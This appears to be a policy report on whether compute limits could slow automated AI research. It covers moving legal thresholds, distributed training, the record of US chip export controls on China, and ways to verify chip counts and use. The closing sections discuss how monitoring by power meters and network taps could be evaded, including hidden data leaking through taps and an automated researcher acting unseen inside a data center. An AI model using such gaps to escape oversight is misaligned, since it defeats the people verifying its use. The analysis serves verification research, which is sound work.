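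A lead may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead, but not for one that wants to stop anyone from gaining a capability. A model that can help people make a biological weapon is still dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. They conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

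A worldwide freeze on the size of training runs would not stop the most advanced AI models from improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year at fixed training compute, a little over half the recent pace. This estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points, and assumes that algorithms would keep improving as fast under the freeze.

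Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion about restrictions on particular countries or groups. Assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, he calculated that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Developers cut off from better chips would then trail the frontier by only two to three years, provided that algorithmic advances remained widely available. With Epoch's tenfold yearly gain and current chip trends, the cost would fall about 700,000-fold in five years.

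### Legal thresholds have to move in two directions

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and none of the thresholds below forbids a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can also designate individual models that fall below it. The US executive order of 2023 used 10²⁶ operations and required the Commerce Department to update the figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶. Under SB 53, a state agency recommends changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can enact them.

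If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the executive order appeared in October 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the model would need 10²³, which 1,000 H100s at 30% efficiency can perform in about four days. Both figures are also below the EU threshold.

Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 125-fold over three years. Officials should raise the threshold about fivefold a year if they want to oversee only the few most advanced developers, but lower it threefold to tenfold a year if they want to cover every model above a fixed level of ability. A law meant to do both would need either two thresholds or a test of capability alongside the count of operations.

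Updating a threshold also requires officials to notice when efficiency accelerates. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where it usually detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two to three months but also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without acceleration. An alarm is therefore reason enough to start an investigation, but a poor basis for changing a legal limit automatically.

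### Gains after training and at run time

A training threshold can also miss improvements that use little training compute. After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, use tools or reason. In estimates collected by Epoch AI, a single technique of this kind usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. For the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the gain on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about a tenfold increase. A developer could therefore train a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations and use such a technique to match an older type of model trained with 2 × 10²⁵, without crossing the EU's threshold. The AI Act and SB 53 both count the compute used for fine-tuning towards the total, but this is much smaller than the amount of training compute it replaces.

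Part of this gain comes from moving compute from training to run time. MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token and wrote far more tokens per answer.

How much this matters depends on how heavily someone uses the model. Suppose a developer cuts training from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁴, but the new model has to write ten times as many tokens for the same work. With 100 billion active parameters, the extra tokens take about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations for each agent-day of research. They cancel out the saving in training compute after ten million agent-days, or 100 days with 100,000 agents. A criminal who needs a few hundred answers keeps almost all of the saving. MIRI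 makes a similar point with a study in which AI-written software exploits cost about $24 each.

Automated research is closer to the first case. A limit on all of a developer's chips, unlike a threshold on training runs, would therefore still cover much of the compute that moves out of training. The limit on run-time compute would also weaken, though probably more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributes about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms. At that rate, chips that can run 100,000 AI researchers of a given ability could run 900,000 after two years.

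### Training spread over many small sites

The 2023 executive order also required reports on large computing clusters, which it defined as machines in a single data center able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. A company with twice as many chips split evenly among ten data centers would have had no cluster to report, although the rule for training runs would still have applied.

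Ordinary training is difficult to split across sites because the chips exchange their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a site has to send 200 gigabytes per exchange, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If a training step takes ten seconds, the chips are idle most of the time. If the sites exchange results only once every 500 steps, the wait adds about 3% to the training time.

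In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a method called DiLoCo to train small language models on eight separate groups of chips. The models performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones, with 500 times less communication during training. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for flagship models.

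Each site has a minimum size because this method requires it to hold a full copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need at least 20 H100s at every site. A site of that size is still far too small to show up in satellite images or power records.

Experiments are easier to spread out than a flagship run. Tests of different ideas don't need to exchange data while they run, so a developer could rent 64 chips in each of a hundred places and run a hundred of the small overnight tests at once. Officials who looked only for large clusters would miss all of these tests. To enforce a limit, they would have to add up each developer's chips across every owner and rental company, including those in other countries.

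## What export controls on China have shown since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The aim is mainly to hold back Chinese military technology and the most capable Chinese AI, not to slow AI research in general. The United States has also pressed allies to restrict sales of the machines that make such chips. These controls are the nearest thing to a field test of limiting compute, because the Chinese developers they target have money, skilled staff and a government that wants them to succeed.

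### Rules that changed almost every year

The first controls were on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended the ban to the best DUV machines in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

The first broad chip rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections to other chips. A second rule covered the H800 a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and H20s, reached China legally in 2024. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000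 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for the H20 too. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule put this into effect by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the number of chips Nvidia shipped to US customers, checks by independent testers in the US, and a 25% tariff on chips on their way to China.

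Few H200s reached the companies that wanted them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large imports, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Later that month, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China without giving a reason. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, those chips had brought in $2.4 billion in Nvidia's latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue.

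An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so the H200s stocked in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Beijing therefore chose to bear part of China's shortage that year to reduce reliance on US technology, and US controls caused only the rest.

Congress may soon make the controls harder to relax. By November the Senate had added three bills to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congressional leaders agreed in early December to include all three in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had yet to pass that version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

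The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry location tracking or another way of keeping count of them. The MATCH Act would extend the equipment controls to most of the DUV machines that China can still buy. US officials would have 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, to persuade allies to adopt the controls before the US imposed them on foreign companies itself.

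Legislators have already softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have stopped ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current version would require the company to get US permission. The most concentrated link in the supply chain is in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government still opposes the act. Its foreign minister said during a November visit to Beijing that the aim was to make sure the act did not pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

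### Machines and memory

Chinese companies stocked up on chipmaking equipment in the years before the controls on it tightened. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

The stockpile lets China make more chips but not much better ones. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes processors for Huawei on DUV machines, which have to print a fine pattern in several passes. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of these chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC's best process packs transistors half as densely as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

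For now, though, Huawei's output depends less on processors than on high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates how Huawei will find memory for the 1.5 million AI chips it makes in 2026:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
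| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Half of the chips have no high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed them for the stage when a model reads a prompt, which needs less memory traffic than writing the answer. Another third rely on foreign memory that the controls were meant to keep out, and Epoch AI expects the old stockpile of it to run out this year.

China's memory makers are expanding fast. Nvidia has about 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these ratios imply that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips would be about 200 times that of Huawei's chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and about 100 times in 2028.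 Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times the domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These forecasts depend on Nvidia keeping to its plans and China's memory makers meeting all of theirs. Even so, they support equipment controls more strongly than the stockpiling would suggest. A shortage at one stage of production reduces the benefit of easing a shortage at another, since extra memory does little for a weak processor.

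### From making chips to using them

IFP estimates that the US has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it. IFP campaigns for tighter controls, and it cites only forthcoming work for the tenfold figure. Other estimates support the general pattern, with somewhat different numbers.

| What the estimate counts | China's share | Ratio of the rest to China |
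|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 compared with Nvidia's | Under 4% | 26 to 1 |
| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% | Nearly 19 to 1 |
| The same with smuggled chips | About 8% | About 11 to 1 |
| All compute that China can use, with rented chips | About an eighth | 7 to 1 |

The first row compares only Huawei and Nvidia. It leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and smaller Chinese designers, and it counts Huawei chips that contain foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's, so IFP's range is plausible as an estimate of what China can make on its own.

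The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which also found that China's share had fallen over time. The third row adds Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. The last row comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The ratio at the low end of that range is about 10 to 1, the same as IFP's. ChinaTalk's central estimate is less favourable to the US, especially since "the rest" includes every other country.

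IFP lists four routes by which the gap narrows: approved sales, smuggling, chips that foreign factories make for Chinese customers, and cloud rental.

Smuggling is the best-studied way around the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which cover about 280,000 H100-equivalents diverted from legitimate supply chains. It scales this total up, assuming that only about a quarter of such diversion becomes public, and discounts cases in which the chips may never have reached China. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The median is 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first and 700,000 for the second. The combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

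The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk produced somewhat lower estimates with overlapping ranges. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would provide.

Two alleged schemes account for almost 90% of the 280,000. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. If smuggling as a whole is that concentrated, officials could stop most of it by watching a few large intermediaries. But large schemes are also easier to discover, so small ones may add up to much more than the known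 cases suggest.

The median estimate is about as much compute as xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time, though many buyers shared it. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, far too few to train a flagship model but enough to run three or four of the small overnight tests at once.

Chinese buyers pay high prices for such chips. In late October 2026, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking over 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, so a laboratory that relied on this market could buy only about a third as many chips with the same money. Export controls can still raise prices sharply when some chips get through, but US controls don't explain all of this increase, because Beijing was also holding back H200s and demand for AI chips was rising worldwide.

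Foreign factories have also made chips for Chinese designers. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. IFP accuses the US government of choosing not to enforce rules that would stop TSMC and Samsung from making AI chips for likely Chinese front companies in third countries. A November 2026 US rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

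### Renting what they could not buy

Until that rule, renting chips was the simplest way around the controls because it appeared to be legal. The October 2023 rule barred companies from exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether this ban covered a data center in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips.

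The White House says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips through cloud services in Thailand. IFP, which relays the claim, calls K3 the best current Chinese model but does not say how many chips Moonshot used or what evidence the White House has. If the claim is true, export controls did not stop Moonshot from training China's leading model on the most advanced US chips, but they did keep those chips outside China, where the US could still try to cut off access.

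In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS 2026). The agency also claims that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023.

Exporters now need a licence to supply any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the limit equals about 750 H100s. Data centers that already serve such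 customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s can finish 19 of the small overnight tests in a day. They need just over seven weeks for the larger test of 10²⁴ operations and 14 years for a flagship run of 10²⁶. The limit therefore prevents a company from training a flagship model on rented chips, but still allows a fair amount of research.

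The limit applies to a single data center, or to several that share computing resources or workloads. If separate experiments at unconnected sites don't count as sharing, a company could stay under the limit at each of ten sites and run ten times as many experiments. Officials may well take a stricter view, but they would first have to find out that the ten customers were the same company.

The rental trade appears to have grown much larger than licensed sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies predicted that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the rate of Nvidia's latest quarter, licensed sales to China would have come to less than $10 billion a year. Controls on finished chips had shifted demand to rented chips more than they had reduced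 it.

### What scarcity did to research

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that became inventive because chips were scarce. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours by its own account. Because the connections between H800s were slow, its engineers set aside part of each processor to manage communication and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data moved between them. They also had the chips do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than longer ones. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that its problem was the embargo on chips, not money.

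Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* generalises from such cases, arguing that a shortage of chips probably prompted many of the efficiency gains that Chinese developers have published, and that tighter US controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it benefits when developers publish their work. The correlation is also hard to interpret because countries that faced no controls were also developing more efficient algorithms and building more chips.

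Even if the controls did prompt those discoveries, DeepSeek published them, so a US company with ten times the chips can use the same methods. China's chip shortage may therefore have sped up research everywhere. Chinese companies' purchases also suggest that better methods have not removed their need for chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered over three million units of a weaker Nvidia chip that US rules allow, at a total list price of more than $35 billion.

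The most useful comparison for automated research is how much developers spend on compute for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much on research compute in a year as OpenAI did in 2024. Yet IFP estimates that Chinese developers are only about eight months behind their US rivals. The Rosetta Stone equation gives roughly the same lag for a developer with a tenth of the training compute and equally good algorithms. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Chinese algorithms are about as good as US ones, even though they were developed with far less compute for experiments.

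Developers who are behind also learn from those ahead, most directly by copying from their models, so Chinese developers may not have found all those algorithms themselves. If they had, it would be strong evidence that limits on experiment compute barely slow research.

A developer can copy from a rival's model by distillation, which means sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The answers contain the results of reinforcement learning that took the rival a great deal of compute, and the copier pays only for the questions and a much cheaper round of training. IFP cites a US industry estimate that countering distillation could lengthen the US lead by about seven months. The companies behind such estimates sell the models being copied and want protection, so the figure may be high. If it is right, the eight-month lag would be about 15 months without distillation.

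Chip controls still have some effect on distillation. IFP points out that a small model learns less from a large one than another large model would, so a developer short of compute gets less out of the larger model's answers. But export controls on hardware don't cover the answers themselves, which leave the country as text.

### Eight months, or four

Estimates of the lag differ. Epoch AI has put open models about four months behind the frontier, and the UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. IFP's eight-month estimate covers Chinese and open models together and is based on historical trends.

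The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Some open models come from outside China, and some Chinese models are closed. The lag on cybersecurity tasks may also differ from the lag on a broad set of tests, particularly if companies that are behind train for well-known benchmarks. All three figures also depend on when companies release their models. A US company that uses a model internally for months before selling it has a longer lead than outsiders can see, and it could use the model for AI research during those months.

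None of the estimates shows how much of the lag the controls caused. Comparing the lag before and after the controls began would help, but the first chip rule came less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there was little earlier competition in language models to measure. Chinese developers might have trailed anyway, because they started later and had less money, or they might have caught up by now if they had had unlimited chips.

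Tighter controls would probably lengthen the US lead more slowly than they widened the gap in chips. Raising the US compute advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold would add about eight months according to the Rosetta Stone equation, and "several months" according to IFP. Adding those eight months to the eight from today's advantage and the seven from ending distillation gives a lead of almost two years, close to IFP's best case of "over 2 years". A hundredfold advantage would be hard to reach, because under the controls so far, a US advantage of 50-fold or more in chip production has become an advantage of only about tenfold in access to chips.

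### A lead and a rival industry

Supporters of the controls point to the lead in compute, and opponents point to the growth of China's chip industry. Both developments are real, but they occurred at different links in the supply chain.

Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein, a broker. Forkast reports Bernstein's projection that Chinese-made AI chips will go from 17% of the home market in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and that domestic capacity will exceed demand in 2028. This projection is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output will stay near 1% of Nvidia's with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, because market share can rise when foreign suppliers leave, and Nvidia has largely left. Chinese companies can supply most of a market that bans and import restrictions have shrunk and still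 make very little compute by world standards.

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competition. ASML expects to make about a fifth of its 2026 sales in China, which gives him a reason to say this, but his argument is plausible because revenue from China helps pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead, and a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy foreign machines has to try local ones. Before legislators softened the bill, one lithography veteran predicted that if servicing were banned, a Chinese rival would take over ASML's machines and perhaps its local staff.

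How much this matters for automated AI research depends on timing. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. If the dangerous period of automation comes before 2030, the controls will have preserved a large difference in compute during that period. If it comes in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped create a second supply chain that no Western government can restrict, which would make a later agreement on compute harder to enforce.

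China has also had the least success replacing foreign technology where export controls changed least. The ban on EUV machines has been in place since 2019, and Chinese chipmakers still have no replacement. The rules on finished chips tightened, loosened and tightened again, which gave buyers time to stock up and gave Beijing a motive and an opportunity to promote Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes one result, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips and has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

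### Moving compute is different from limiting it

Export controls determine who gets chips without reducing how many the world makes. When the rule on cloud rental came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it would not affect the company's total revenue because other customers were waiting. IFP uses the same point to argue for controls, since every chip sold to China is one that a US organisation can't use. The chips that Chinese developers lost therefore went to developers elsewhere, including some at the frontier of automated research, so the record since 2022 provides no evidence about what happens when total compute for research stops growing.

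The experience with export controls on China may understate what a worldwide limit would do. Chinese developers kept up partly by learning from companies that had plenty of chips. Under a worldwide limit, nobody would be running the large experiments that followers now learn from. Smugglers and cloud customers also rely on places with surplus chips, and the surplus would be smaller if every country took part.

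A worldwide limit would also be harder to maintain. Although the US gains an advantage from restricting China, it has approved chip sales, left chip rental unrestricted for three years and, if IFP is right, declined to enforce some of its own rules. Nvidia lobbied successfully against an earlier bill that would have given US buyers priority in buying its chips. A government that restricted its own leading companies would face similar lobbying from all of them, and would have to trust that rival governments were resisting it too.

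The controls have mostly depended on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, not on what the chips are used for. The rental rule makes a small exception for recommender systems, the software that picks what shoppers and social media users see. Controls of this kind are enough to hold back a rival country. But to limit only automated research, officials would have to know how the chips are being used, and four years of export controls have given them almost no practice at finding out.

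## Engineering tests of whether outsiders can count chips and see their use

A regulator who wants to limit research through hardware has to know where the chips are and what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly. Inspectors have to check that developers describe their declared computing truthfully, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing in either a known data center or a hidden one.

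### From the factory to the building

New chips are the easiest to count. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that inspectors start at the factories that make high-bandwidth memory and processors, then follow the parts through packaging. Inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. They could then check that the number of chips each factory makes, minus the number scrapped, equals the number delivered to known buyers.

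Nobody kept such a balance for the chips already in use, so researchers estimate the total from company accounts. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by the model's estimated price. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025. After adding estimates for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI put the world total at over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

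A world total doesn't show who owns the chips. Epoch AI assigns them to the largest owners and puts the rest in a category called "Other", for which it has no full breakdown. In April 2026 it found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from this category. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Governments that could read the companies' books would make better estimates, but they would be looking for hidden stocks smaller than that error.

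Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one of several verification methods, partly because what companies publish is not enough to track construction. A site's power supply also limits how many chips can run there. At the power use per chip of the Amazon cluster described earlier, 225,000 H100s would need about 280 megawatts before cooling, while the 64 chips in the small overnight test would need 80 kilowatts.

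Many large sites are visible to outsiders but have not been identified. As of early 2025, Epoch AI had used public sources to catalogue only 10–20% of the world's AI clusters, measured by computing power. The catalogue covered 43% of Meta's computing power, 10% of Amazon's cloud division's, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies have better sources but don't publish how much they cover.

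Location checks could keep the count up to date after delivery. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that its owner can't copy. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing would need at least about 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

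A fast reply therefore rules out distant locations, but a slow one might only mean that the connection is slow. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or somewhere else, so an inspector has to go and look. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing, so it is easier for companies to accept but can't be used to recognise research.

### The share that could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published Plan A in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and audit each other's data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers too large to hide, and the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers would lead to the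 rest.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, says that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that their owners could declare. Those sites alone would then hold more than the 98.5% that governments could supposedly trace by all methods combined. The figures may come from different calculations, or the lower one may allow for owners who declare a site but not all of its chips.

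The weakest part of the derivation is its reliance on customer records, which identify only the first buyer. Smugglers get around these records by having someone other than the real user buy the chips first. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 has an uncertainty interval 1.3 million wide, and CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes detailed data on smuggling as difficult to collect under existing laws. China's government could find and declare many of these chips, but a government that meant to cheat would leave out the ones its rival had the least evidence of.

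If 98.5% is right, the undeclared 1.5% of a world stock of 15 million is 225,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the middle of the price range that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, that sum would rent 228,000 H100s for a year. The undeclared chips could therefore match the compute that OpenAI, the leading developer, used for experiments in the year it released its first reasoning model. The comparison is rough, because prices of $1.50 to $3 give 171,000 to 342,000 chips and not all of the $4.5 billion paid for experiments.

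No single project would get all 225,000 chips. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% to each country separately, and Chinese companies own about 8% of the world's AI chips, including smuggled ones, so the remainder in China would be about 18,000. The table assumes that the chips run at 30% efficiency and that one project controls them all.

| | 1.5% of the world's chips | 1.5% of Chinese companies' chips |
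|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 225,000 | 18,000 |
| Small overnight tests (10²¹ operations) | 5,800 a day | 460 a day |
| Larger tests (10²⁴ operations) | 6 a day | 1 every two days |
| Time for a flagship run (10²⁶ operations) | 17 days | 7 months |

Even 18,000 chips would support a serious research programme by the standards of the published innovations that Barnett examined. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless reports a calculation that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This estimate seems optimistic because Plan A also requires AI companies to publish their research methods, which a hidden project could use without repeating the experiments behind them. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, then after two years 18,000 chips could train what now takes 1.8 million. The hidden project would have no lead in methods, but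 it could ignore limits that everyone else obeyed.

An early start would help the inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so 1.5% of the stock one year later would be about 740,000 H100-equivalents. If governments instead tracked every new chip from the start, the hidden stock would stop growing. If total capacity kept growing at the same rate, the hidden share would fall below 0.5% after a year and to about 0.14% after two.

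### Metering power and network traffic

A power meter is the least intrusive instrument inspectors can use inside a declared data center. In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, a developer declares its jobs, and inspectors check that these add up to the amount of computing implied by the site's power use. To do this, inspectors need to know how much power each job should take when it runs efficiently, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

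Small accounting errors leave room for a lot of research. If the accounts for a site with 100,000 H100s are accurate to within 5%, as many as 5,000 chips could do undeclared work without creating a discrepancy that inspectors could rely on. That many chips can finish 128 of the small overnight tests in a day.

Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, record more. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a tap that notes the time of each message and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes. The inspector gets the fingerprints, and the developer keeps the messages. When the inspector later challenges a fingerprint, the developer feeds the original message into a sealed cluster. The cluster confirms the match and checks whether the work was allowed, without showing the message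 to the inspector.

The cost depends on which cables the taps are on:

| Position of the taps | What they record | Cost, as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Between the data center and the outside world | Commands, prompts and answers | Under 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Data sets read, models loaded and saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between groups of chips | A sample of the numbers exchanged during training and large-scale use | 0.2–1.5% |

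Taps on the outside connections are cheap because text takes up little space. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Nvidia chips serving customers produces 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, including packaging, that is less than one gigabit a second, which an ordinary network card can handle. Even with a hundred times that traffic per unit, the parts for taps at a site of 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, compared with roughly $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, an xAI data center.

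Cankaya argues that perfect coverage of these outside connections would, in principle, make other taps unnecessary, because the developer's instructions and the results all have to cross them. This argument is weaker once AI systems do the research, because an automated researcher inside the building can write the instructions, start the experiments and read the results without sending any of it out.

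Some hidden communication might also get through a tapped connection. Cankaya's rough estimate is 100 bits a second, and he calls the lack of a measurement the most important gap in knowledge about these taps. At that rate, stealing a 200-gigabyte model would take about 500 years, but sending a page of text would take four minutes. A tap that protects a model from theft might therefore still let an outside research team direct experiments inside.

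Taps between chips have a different weakness, which is that the simplest ones work only on optical fibre, while chips within a rack often communicate over copper. Cankaya expects copper taps to be expensive, to require help from the equipment makers and to take at least a year to develop before manufacturing can begin. Taps placed between groups of linked chips could miss an entire flagship run, because some of Google's groups contain more than 9,000 chips.

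The parts themselves are proven. The German stock exchange has dozens of similar devices that record traders' messages with precise timestamps. Cankaya still wants to see a working prototype in an AI data center, so no one has measured how often such a system catches undeclared work.

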